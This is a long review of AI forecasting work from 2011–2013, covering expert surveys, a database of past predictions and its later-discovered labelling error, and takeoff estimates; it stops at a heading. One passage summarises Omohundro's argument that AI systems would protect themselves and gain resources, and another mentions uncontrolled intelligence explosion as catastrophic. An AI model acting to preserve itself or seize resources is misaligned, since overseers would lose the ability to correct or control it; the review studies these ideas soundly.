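# AI forecasting in 2011–2013: past predictions, expert surveys and intelligence explosion microeconomics

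## The two questions, and Muehlhauser's review of ways to date human-level AI

AI forecasting means estimating what machines will be able to do and when. Its main subject has long been human-level AI, a system that can do roughly whatever a human mind can do. Since the 1950s, researchers have guessed when it would arrive, often in passing. Between 2011 and 2013, a small group tried to be more systematic by collecting old predictions, polling experts and asking which forecasting methods deserve any trust.

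Most of them worked at one of two institutes. At the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Their colleague Stuart Armstrong studied past predictions with Kaj Sotala in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Sotala belonged to the other institute, a Californian nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Luke Muehlhauser was its executive director from 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI's best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, studied AI that improves itself.

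The group asked when human-level AI would arrive and how fast AI would then improve to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses human performance in nearly all fields. Forecasters usually answer the first question with a median estimate, the year by which they think human-level AI is as likely as not to have arrived. People in the field call the period between human-level AI and superintelligence the takeoff, and they call a very quick one a "hard" or "fast" takeoff.

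The second question goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1959 report, which Muehlhauser later quoted in a history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Good imagined a machine good enough to "be put to work on designing an even better machine". Good wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur, and people could hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. In this intelligence explosion, each improvement makes the designer better at finding the next one. Good estimated that the first really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if it came within a century at all. That range runs from about 1972 to 1989. By 1970 Good's estimate had moved to 1993, give or take a decade, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*.

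Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, a colleague at the Singularity Institute, joined the two questions in a chapter called *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, which they drafted in public in 2011 and published in 2012. They defended three claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
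3. An uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

Only the first claim is about dates, and it is modest enough that someone who expected human-level AI in 2090 could accept it. But how urgent the other two are depends a lot on whether human-level AI is 20 years away or 90, a question Muehlhauser addressed the following year.

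### *When Will AI Be Created?*

Muehlhauser published *When Will AI Be Created?* on MIRI's website on 15 May 2013. That week, Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* wrote that he expected AI as smart as humans by 2040, and writers at *Forbes* and *The Economist* roughly agreed. Katja Grace, who went on to publish much of the later work on AI timelines, summarized the essay for an online reading group in 2014. Her summary, *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, presents the essay as mostly a list of forecasting methods and reasons to distrust each one.

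Muehlhauser started with expert opinion. Several surveys existed, but he suspected that they sampled optimists too often to be of much use. Two polls in Grace's list show how much the results can depend on who is asked. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 82% of respondents said that human-level AI was more than 50 years away or would never come. At a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose researchers aim directly at human-level machines, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of reaching that goal by 2040. Muehlhauser also thought, as Armstrong and Sotala had, that experts tend to do badly at tasks like predicting when AI will arrive.

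Grace later tried to measure the sampling problem using public predictions that MIRI had gathered. The AGI researchers' dates looked like the optimistic half of the dates from AI researchers in general. She concluded that polling enthusiasts probably shifts the median by a few decades at most, and added that the enthusiasts might know more. If she is right, Muehlhauser was a bit too harsh on surveys, because a poll can still rule out some dates if the size of its error is roughly known, even when that error is as large as a few decades.

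Hardware trends were the next candidate and probably the most popular, with about half of the 21 analyses in AI Impacts' list relying on them. The forecaster estimates how much computation a human brain performs, then uses the falling price of computing to project when that much will become affordable. Muehlhauser objected to the further assumption that software would arrive at about the same time, since software looked like the real bottleneck. He later gave the example of a honeybee in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but nobody could yet build a tiny robot that fends for itself outdoors.

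The error can also be in the opposite direction. AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated* points out that human programmers may find better software than evolution did, in which case human-level AI would need much less than a brain's worth of hardware. Chess programs reached human level with much less hardware than that.

The first step is also unreliable because estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, and the answer depends heavily on which one the forecaster picks. The roboticist Hans Moravec projected in 1978 that brain-equivalent hardware would be cheap within ten years. In 2009 he predicted that a $1,000 version was still 20 to 30 years away. Yet by 2015 one method associated with Moravec implied that brain-equivalent computing could already be rented for about $3 an hour.

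Despite these objections, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built a much more elaborate version of the method in 2020 and got a median estimate of around 2050. A later review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), reports that progress since then has exceeded Cotra's assumptions. It also repeats a version of the old objection that the step from brain-equivalent computing to AGI is an undemonstrated assumption.

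If software is the bottleneck, the obvious approach is to extrapolate software progress instead, but Muehlhauser noted that software often improves in jumps and that it is hard to decide what to measure. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, avoided the need for a metric by asking researchers how far their own subfield of AI had come in the past 20 years, as a fraction of the distance to human level. A common answer was 5%. Grace took the answers to imply a wait of about 200 years (a steady 5% every 20 years would take nearer 400). Both figures are very different from what researchers say when asked for a date. It's unclear which kind of answer to believe, though researchers answering Hanson could at least draw on work they had seen themselves.

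Finally, Muehlhauser listed events that could upset any trend over such long periods. Some would slow AI down:

- an end to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip
- the exhaustion of the easy discoveries
- the collapse of society
- a loss of appetite for building AI, for example because of fears about safety

Others would speed it up, such as a discovery in neuroscience that reveals the brain's algorithms, enhancement of human researchers, or quantum computing. He also named a tipping point in the incentives to develop AI, and in 2015 he said it had arguably been under way while he was writing about it. The AI scientist Stuart Russell had described the mechanism. Once a technique is good enough to sell, even small improvements are worth large sums, which pays for more research. Russell estimated that industry had probably invested more in AI in five years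 than governments had since the field began.

Muehlhauser concluded that the evidence does not justify confidence that human-level AI will arrive within 30 years (by 2043) or that it will take more than 100 (after 2113). This forecast is loose enough that people with median estimates of 2050 and 2100 could both accept it. He suggested improving forecasts by putting numbers on predictions, naming concrete signposts to watch for, combining many people's forecasts, and breaking big questions into smaller ones.

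Respectable opinion has since shifted toward earlier dates. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner as observing that, before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant something like 10 to 20 years and "long" ones meant no sign of AGI in the next 30. Its current example of a long timeline is that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. His median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045, which would have counted as fairly soon in 2013.

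Wide uncertainty can also imply a strong claim, because anyone who spreads their belief evenly over thousands of years is nearly certain that human-level AI won't arrive in the next twenty. Muehlhauser's essay referred to a video conversation between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013) made available in writing two weeks later. In those years Aaronson held that, for all anyone knew, human-level AI might take thousands of years. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson admits to not foreseeing generative AI and says the "thousands of years" line had felt like radical uncertainty at the time.

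### A forecast from elapsed time alone

In *Predicting AGI* (2013), Benja Fallenstein, a research associate at MIRI, and Alex Mennen, a student at Berkeley, proposed how someone who knows almost nothing should spread their belief over possible dates. They forecast when researchers will be able to see clearly how much work remains, which is slightly different from forecasting AGI itself. Their introduction, as quoted in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), describes this as predicting when AI "will start taxiing to the runway", with takeoff coming later.

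Their tool was the Pareto distribution, a curve with a lot of probability early on and a very long tail. The simplest version needs one input, the time that people have already spent trying. Suppose that every year carries the same chance of success, at some rate r that nobody knows, and treat all values of r as equally likely to begin with. If 60 years then pass without success, high values of r become implausible, and the weight on each value shrinks in proportion to e^(−60r). For any given r, the chance of a further t years without success is e^(−rt). Averaging that over the remaining weights gives

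chance of t more years without success = 60 / (60 + t)

The median is the t that makes this one half, which is 60. So after 60 years of failure, the forecaster should give even odds of success within the next 60. The chance of success is 1 − 60/90, or about 33%, within 30 years and 1 − 60/160, or about 62%, within 100 years. AI Impacts reports that Fallenstein and Mennen also got a median of about 60 years, depending on the exact distribution.

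That last qualification matters a good deal. The general Pareto formula raises 60/(60 + t) to some power, and the simple version sets the power to 1. Other choices give very different answers:

| Power | Median wait | Chance within 30 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 years | 18% | 39% |
| 1 | 60 years | 33% | 62% |
| 2 | 25 years | 56% | 86% |

Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that short-term plans deserve much more emphasis than they would under a less skewed distribution with the same median. The simple version of their curve gives a 14% chance of success within ten years, while a bell curve with the same 60-year median and a standard deviation of 20 years gives less than 1%.

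The method is the simplest form of the outside view, which forecasts a case from the record of similar cases and ignores the case's own workings. It leaves out nearly everything people know about AI, so a year in which a few dozen academics worked on the problem counts as much as a year in which whole industries did. It also gives absurd forecasts for the field's early years. One year after the field's founding, it would have given even odds of success within one more year and 91% within ten. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* addresses the first fault by counting researchers and computing power as well as years. Its estimate was about 8% for AGI by 2036, but even this improved version depends heavily on what the forecaster decides to count.

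### Shulman's 2083

Carl Shulman and Yudkowsky were colleagues who shared an office and most of their assumptions, but they disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive. In a 2013 discussion on Less Wrong, the forum where many of MIRI's researchers and supporters wrote, Shulman mentioned a median near the end of the century for AI that can do almost anything a human can, assuming no catastrophe intervened. Yudkowsky was astonished, and replied that nobody even half-sane had ever given him so late a median. He later asked for an exact figure, and Shulman averaged several recent guesses to get 2083.

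Shulman argued from rates of progress. AI had benefited from about 60 years of rapidly improving hardware, which would probably improve more slowly as the parts on a chip approached the size of atoms. In games, speech, vision and navigation, big innovations did not seem to be coming faster than before, and on those trends, tasks far easier than general intelligence would take decades more work. Hanson's survey suggested the same. The people who expected AGI before mid-century mostly came from groups of AGI enthusiasts.

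Yudkowsky asked what else he would have to believe if he were told that AGI had arrived only in 2120, with no great catastrophe before then. He would conclude that Moore's law had all but stopped by about 2033, that academic AI had stagnated, and that machine learning had hit a plateau or never become general. Probably nobody had solved protein folding either. He found it hard to believe all of these things together.

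With hindsight, Yudkowsky was closer to right on at least two of these. Machine learning did not plateau, and DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020. But Shulman's reading of the trends was reasonable in early 2013, and he called his own estimate unstable. More strikingly, the gap had gone unnoticed. Another commenter had assumed that the institute's core researchers had agreed on a forecast long before, since so much of their work depended on it. Yudkowsky had assumed something similar, and 2083 fell outside the range he thought they all shared.

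### The review for Open Philanthropy

Muehlhauser wrote about the subject again in October 2015 and revised the piece several times in 2016. He answered "Very little" to the question of what anyone knew about timelines. Much of his view was unchanged. He still gave hardware extrapolation very little weight, and he repeated his list of possible disruptions.

Muehlhauser defined the target more precisely, though. He borrowed Müller and Bostrom's term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning an AI at least equal to a typical human in most professions, and suggested a test for it. The machine should match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, with up to six months of training for each and at up to 10,000 times the worker's cost. He noted that by the time a machine passed in the last of these occupations, it would probably be vastly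 superhuman in many of the others. The date of "human-level" AI therefore depends on which human skill is hardest to automate.

He had also come to view surveys a little more favorably. Most still had badly chosen samples, but he considered Müller and Bostrom's poll of the most-cited living AI scientists an exception. He reasoned that experts could have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away, but they hadn't. He found it interesting that their dates roughly matched the hardware extrapolations, but gave this little weight because many of the experts had probably read those extrapolations. He also worried that people with no idea when a technology will come may just say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner sounds reckless and anything later sounds overconfident. The median forecast did seem to have moved about a year later for every year that passed.

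In May 2016 Muehlhauser added a history of past forecasts, to test the common view that AI researchers have always promised too much. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and thought that later writers had exaggerated even that. After 1973 few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial "expert systems" for narrow tasks. Most of the failed optimism therefore came from one generation, which weakens the argument that today's forecasts must be too early because the old ones were.

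Muehlhauser also had a theory about disagreements like the one between Shulman and Yudkowsky. Almost no forecaster wrote down enough of their reasoning for someone who disagreed to find the number in dispute. In conversation he could sometimes change a person's mind about one part of their model, such as how much weight to give past failures, but their final date hardly moved. He suspected that the date did not come from the parts people argued about, and that this might be true of his own forecasts.

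Muehlhauser still gave a 70% confidence interval of 10 to 120 years for the wait until HLMI. He confidently predicted that it would not arrive within ten years, partly based on a rough list of abilities that AI still lacked. At the time, the most general AI system could not beat the whole library of games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. He added that if he forgot his interval and someone asked him again, he might well say 15 to 90 years.

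## Armstrong and Sotala's study of past predictions, and the error found in it

Muehlhauser's distrust of expert forecasts in 2013 came partly from a 2012 paper by Armstrong and Sotala. They studied predictions about AI made since 1950 and concluded that experts' predictions were no different from everyone else's. That conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet, but some of their other findings have held up.

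Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute and collected 257 predictions about AI. According to Armstrong's post *AI timeline predictions* (2012), they interpreted "prediction" broadly enough to include the argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 of the 257 gave some sort of date for human-level AI, by which Armstrong and Sotala meant a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a human's.

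Few of the 95 gave a single year with odds attached, so Armstrong went through the list and reduced each one to a median estimate:

- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down.
- If the source reported the views of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If the predictor gave a date only for some weaker AI, or only for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

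When a prediction gave a range of dates, Armstrong recorded the midpoint, rounded down to a whole year. If someone wrote in 2000 that human-level AI would arrive between 2020 and 2045, he would record 2032, a wait of 32 years. Vague wording was harder to record. Written in 2000, "within thirty years" could mean a range, which gives 2015, or an end date, which gives 2030. Armstrong read extracts from the sources to decide which was meant. These decisions could affect the results, because one of the paper's main findings is that predictions cluster at 16 to 25 years ahead, and the midpoint rule can turn "within 40 years" into 20.

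### Why experts might do badly

Armstrong and Sotala expected poor forecasts even before they looked at the data. They borrowed a table from the psychologist James Shanteau, who had listed ten features of tasks that experts do well, each with its opposite. Four of the ten are especially relevant to AI:

| Experts do well when | Experts do badly when | Dating human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| they get feedback | they get none | Almost no feedback for decades |
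| the task repeats | the task is unique | Nobody has ever built such a machine |
| the problem splits into parts | it doesn't | Forecasters could split it, but many don't try |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors | People do expect errors |

Only the last row favors the forecasters. Feedback matters most, because someone who predicts human-level AI in 2045 may die before the prediction can be checked.

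This is a reason to expect bad forecasts, but it doesn't show how bad they will be. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that experts predict some things very well, such as the outcomes of chemical reactions. AI Impacts had not investigated how much the features in the table reduce accuracy.

Forecasters can also get more feedback by making short-term predictions along the way. A 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records, to predict the length of the tasks AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a skilled person needs. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organization METR put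 one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. All three groups could therefore see within weeks that their forecasts were probably too low, whereas people forecasting human-level AI in 2012 had no comparable feedback.

### Steady work and insight

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between goals that take only money and hard work, which they called "grind", and goals that need a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Video games, for example, often come out late, but seldom absurdly late. It is much harder to predict when someone will have a new idea, and the paper's examples were two open problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.

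Forecasts based on hardware assume that human-level AI needs only steady work, not new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala thought that few of the people making these forecasts had shown this. The main exception was work on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. If AI does need new ideas, its arrival is harder to predict than a mathematical proof, because mathematicians know exactly what they are trying to prove.

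One of the two problems has since been solved. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Dozens of people compiled it, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

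P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. By the end of the week before Thanksgiving, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released AI proofs of VP versus VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the problem. Complexity theorists have considered it a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*), but nobody knows yet whether the new proofs help with P versus NP.

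Armstrong and Sotala had said only that the date of a Riemann proof would be hard to predict, so the proof doesn't refute them. They also suggested that the problem's age was some evidence that a solution wasn't close, which was probably a mistake. In AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, the time that notable conjectures take to prove fits an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years. On such a curve, an old conjecture is just as likely to be proved next year as a new one. The chance of a proof within 14 years of 2012 was therefore 1 − 2^(−14/100), or about 9%. So people can estimate the rough odds of an insight, but the odds are spread over so many decades that they hardly help predict its date.

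To do better than 9%, someone in 2012 would have needed to know when AI would become good at mathematics, which is part of what Armstrong and Sotala were trying to find out. The proof also makes their distinction between insight and grind less clear. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes Quanta's coverage, which describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. If labs can get new ideas by spending more time and computing power, some insights may become about as predictable as grind, but one solved problem and one unsolved problem are too few to tell.

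### What the 95 predictions showed

The predicted dates varied widely. Experts often differed by fifty years, and seven predictions were for after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala took this as strong evidence that experts predict badly. Most of the dates must be wrong by decades, since they can't all be right. But AI Impacts notes that the predictions could still be informative as a group.

The predictions also clustered. Of the 62 "expert" predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and so did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). Those labels turned out to be wrong, but the total of 34 out of 95 doesn't depend on them. If people had spread their dates evenly over the next 75 years, a ten-year band would have held about 13% of the predictions.

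A cynical explanation for predictions of about 20 years is that this is soon enough to make the predictor's work sound important, but late enough that the predictor will retire before anyone can prove them wrong. But people may also have honestly thought that AI would take about 20 years, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. A prediction of 16 to 25 years made in 2012 would put AI between 2028 and 2037, which looks much more reasonable in 2026 than it did then.

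Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012. The gaps between when they were made and the dates they gave looked much like those in the other predictions, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer forecasters were making the same mistakes. But I. J. Good and his contemporaries had had much more time to be proved wrong than recent forecasters. A prediction made in 1962 could have given a date almost 50 years away and still failed by 2012, while one made in 2005 could have failed only if its date was within about six years. The failed predictions were therefore bound to be old or short-range, whatever biases the forecasters had.

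According to Armstrong's post, the database also contains no predictions from before the 1990s that put AI more than 50 years away. Early skeptics tended to call AI impossible, which left no date to record. Even if old and new forecasters did say "about 20 years" equally often, that wouldn't make the new ones wrong, since anyone who said it 20 years before human-level AI arrived would have been right.

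Armstrong and Sotala then tested the Maes–Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named it in 2007. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Pattie Maes of MIT, who reportedly compared predictions of mind uploading with the years in which the predictors would turn 70 and found that they matched, but nobody kept the data. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions in their set. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which they counted as evidence against the law.

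However, they didn't work out what share would fall there by chance. Their graph covered predictions up to 30 years on either side of the expected death. If predictions were spread evenly over those 60 years, about 17% would fall within five years of the expected death, so 22% is slightly more than chance and isn't much evidence either way.

Age is a better test, because under the law a 70-year-old should predict a much shorter wait than a 30-year-old. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the database, the correlation between age and predicted wait is practically zero (−0.017). With about 65 predictions, a strong effect is unlikely, but a correlation of −0.2 could easily have gone unnoticed. The law may still hold for uploading, which could save the predictor's life more directly than human-level AI.

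### The misread column

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (May 2016) reported that the paper's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. The public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert, but one of its columns for how people had arrived at their predictions was "expert authority". It applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, exactly the numbers of "experts" and "non-experts" in the paper. Sotala thought that this column must have been used to identify experts, and both he and Armstrong agreed that the finding was based on an error.

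"Expert authority" seems to have meant that a prediction relied on some expert's judgment without further reasons. An expert who gave an argument or a model was therefore counted as a "non-expert", and a journalist who relied on experts could be counted as an "expert". For example, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter was counted as a non-expert and the magazine journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Five people, including Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups because the database held several predictions by each of them. Given this overlap, it isn't very surprising that the two groups gave similar dates.

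These repeated names made up just over a tenth of the data. Grace thought that about 10 of the 95 entries were obviously dubious and that 30 were dubious for other reasons. The labels were therefore related to expertise, but too weakly to support a conclusion about experts. Armstrong and Sotala had mostly compared predictions that came with stated reasons to predictions that didn't. The similarity didn't surprise Grace, since Kurzweil's date hardly changes whether or not he mentions hardware trends.

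Armstrong then sorted the predictors by field:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

He concluded that AGI researchers were optimistic, much like futurists, and that every group except "others" still favored dates 10 to 25 years away. But the groups are tiny, as the percentages in the middle column fit counts of 7 in 13, 6 in 22, 7 in 15 and 1 in 8. If AGI researchers and other AI researchers held the same views, AGI researchers would still lead by at least this much by chance about one time in nine. The 10-to-25-year band is also wider than the paper's 16 to 25 years, so these shares aren't comparable with the original 34%.

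The cleaned database gives similar results. Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts removed duplicates, summaries of surveys and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, which left about 65 predictions. They also replaced Armstrong's single date with two: the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not, and the latest year by which it implied that AI was less likely than not. Someone who says "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second date. The overall medians for the two dates were 2037 and 2033, a few years later than the 2030 that Armstrong's method gave. Among predictions since 2000, the median for the first date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

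After the correction, the database no longer supports the claim that experts and laypeople predict the same dates. It doesn't show that experts are more accurate either, since the data can't establish whether the AGI researchers or their more cautious colleagues were right. The data still show huge disagreement between forecasters and a cluster of predictions around 20 years ahead.

The similarity between old and new predictions still holds, but in a weaker form. Predictions from before and after 2000 gave similar waits for AI, but most of them were made within 20 years of each other. The six from before 1980 all gave waits shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 64. This fits Muehlhauser's finding that the worst hype came from the first generation of researchers.

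### Public statements and surveys

The database mostly contains predictions that people chose to make in public, which is another weakness that better labels can't fix. People who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it, and publishers have more reason to print their predictions.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* also describes a bias in how the original collectors recorded predictions. Kurzweil bet the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can be mistaken for a human in conversation. The database included Kurzweil's side of the bet but not Kapor's. It also included several predictions of "70 years" from a group that had apparently been asked to choose between within 70 years, much later, and never. The collectors kept only the "within 70 years" answers, so the 70-year figure came from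 whoever wrote the question.

Surveys should suffer less from this, because people answer them when asked and usually anonymously. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. Three surveys had later medians, by 7, 11 and 23 years, one had a median two years earlier, and the other three fell within the expected range. Overall, survey dates seemed to be about a decade later. Armstrong and Sotala had found a gap in the same direction, but AI Impacts objected that they had compared a survey from 1973 with statements mostly from recent decades.

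Even the newer comparison is rough, because someone who expects AI by 2030 might say only that it will exist by 2060, and the database would then record 2060. But a bias of about ten years is small compared with the fifty-year gaps between individual forecasters.

### Five famous predictions

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh repeated the mistaken result in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), two years before the correction. They wrote that they had no evidence of a difference between expert and non-expert predictions, and that the two groups' dates had standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. But most of the paper consists of five case studies, which don't depend on the misread column.

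Two of the five weren't about dates. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following written rules. He argued that a computer program could likewise give perfect answers without understanding anything. His argument puts no limit on what AI can do, but Armstrong and colleagues drew a testable prediction from the intuitions behind it. If programmers in 1980 were mistaking labels like "red" and "block" for real understanding, their approach would fail, as it later did.

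The other was Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that AI systems of almost any design would try to improve themselves, protect themselves and gain resources. Armstrong and colleagues agreed that this could happen, but thought that calling it very likely required further assumptions. They pointed out that many humans don't seek power or try to become more rational.

Kurzweil's predictions were the easiest to score. In 1999 he made many predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues split into 172 statements and gave to nine volunteers in random order. The volunteers made 531 judgments and rated 42% of them true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, with the rest unclear. Armstrong and colleagues found 42% impressive because the predictions were often quite specific, but it is hard to know whether it is without another forecaster's score on similar questions. Kurzweil himself judged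 102 of 108 predictions correct. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of steady exponential progress in computing deserved more trust than his judgment.

The remaining two cases are the most relevant to whether to trust experts. In 1955 four leading computing researchers proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. They knew as much about computers as anyone and had divided the problem into sensible parts, but they badly underestimated how hard it was. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy. He correctly predicted that the optimism would fade and that the ambiguity of human language would be a serious obstacle, but he went too far in suggesting that digital computers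 might be close to their limits.

Anyone who judged by credentials in 1965 would have sided with the researchers over Dreyfus. But most outsiders' predictions are wrong too, so Armstrong and colleagues didn't conclude that outsiders deserve more trust. Dreyfus is also famous partly because many of his criticisms turned out to be right, and a fair test of outsiders would have to include forgotten critics.

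## The Müller–Bostrom survey of experts, 2012–2013

The predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied came from people who had chosen to make them in public. Müller and Bostrom instead emailed a short questionnaire to about 550 people, some of whom had probably never published a prediction. They wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, and told readers to treat the results with some caution. Bostrom used the results in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the risks of AI.

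| Group | Members | Date of survey | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki | November 2012 | 43 of 88 (49%) |
| AGI | Participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI and its risks | December 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of 250 (10%) |
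| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | May 2013 | 29 of 100 (29%) |
| All | | | 170 of 549 (31%) |

Anyone who belonged to two groups got one questionnaire but counted in both, so the 170 may include a few people twice.

Müller and Bostrom thought that terms like "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" would tie the survey to one camp, so they coined HLMI for a machine that is no worse than a typical human at "most human professions". Then they asked four questions:

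1. Which research approaches might contribute the most to HLMI?
2. If science continues "without major negative disruption", by what year would you see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that HLMI exists?
3. If HLMI exists at some point, how likely is it that a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" will follow within 2 years, and within 30 years?
4. If HLMI exists at some point, how good or bad will its overall impact on humanity be in the long run?

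The first question was partly meant to make people think about what HLMI would require before they estimated when it would arrive. Cognitive science was the most popular answer, at 48%. Neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. Today's leading systems are neural networks trained on enormous datasets with very fast hardware. These three things have mattered most so far, but each was chosen by fewer than half of respondents. People's choices had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave.

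### The dates

For the second question, respondents picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never". The first three columns of figures are medians.

| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Mean year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |
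| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 |

The groups agreed more than their backgrounds would suggest. People at the PT-AI conference mostly did theoretical work and often doubted claims of easy progress, but their median date for an even chance was slightly earlier than the most-cited researchers'. The pooled median was 2040, the same as the AGI group's, while the other three groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. The average of the four group medians is 2047. The paper's abstract gives "2040-2050", which is a fairer summary than 2040 alone.

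The mean year for an even chance of HLMI was 41 years later than the median. Respondents could give any year from 2012 to 5000, so extreme answers could only make the mean later. If nine people say 2040 and one says 2450, the median is 2040 and the mean is 2081. The median is a better guide to the typical respondent, but it doesn't show that a few thought HLMI might take many centuries.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of both the mean and the median. There were 2 for the 10% chance, 7 for the 50% chance and 28 for the 90% chance. The median could have included them, unlike the mean, because "never" is later than any year. Including the 7 would probably have made little difference to the 50% median of 2040. But the 28 were a sixth of all respondents, and including them would move the 90% median from the middle of the dated answers to about 60% of the way through them, in order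 of date. So 2075 is probably too early as a summary of everyone who replied.

About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in the first question, so they should have answered "never" to the second, but at most seven did. The others presumably misread one of the questions, skipped the date or didn't take the first question very seriously.

### Superintelligence and its effects

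The groups disagreed much more about what would happen after HLMI. The first two columns of figures in this table are medians, and the last is a mean.

| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years | Bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% | 36% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% | 19% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% | 21% |
| All | 10% | 75% | 31% |

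According to the abstract, experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. This fits the AGI group's answers well, but the most-cited researchers put the chance at about 50%. No group's median estimate for the chance of a takeoff in under two years was above 15%.

The AGI group was also the most worried. Its members gave "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" an average probability of 24%, compared to 8% in TOP100. These are means, so a few very high answers could account for much of the difference. Tom Ziemke, one of the respondents, noted in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* that the last two questions made people who didn't believe in HLMI assume that it would exist, so their answers are hard to interpret.

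### Were they experts?

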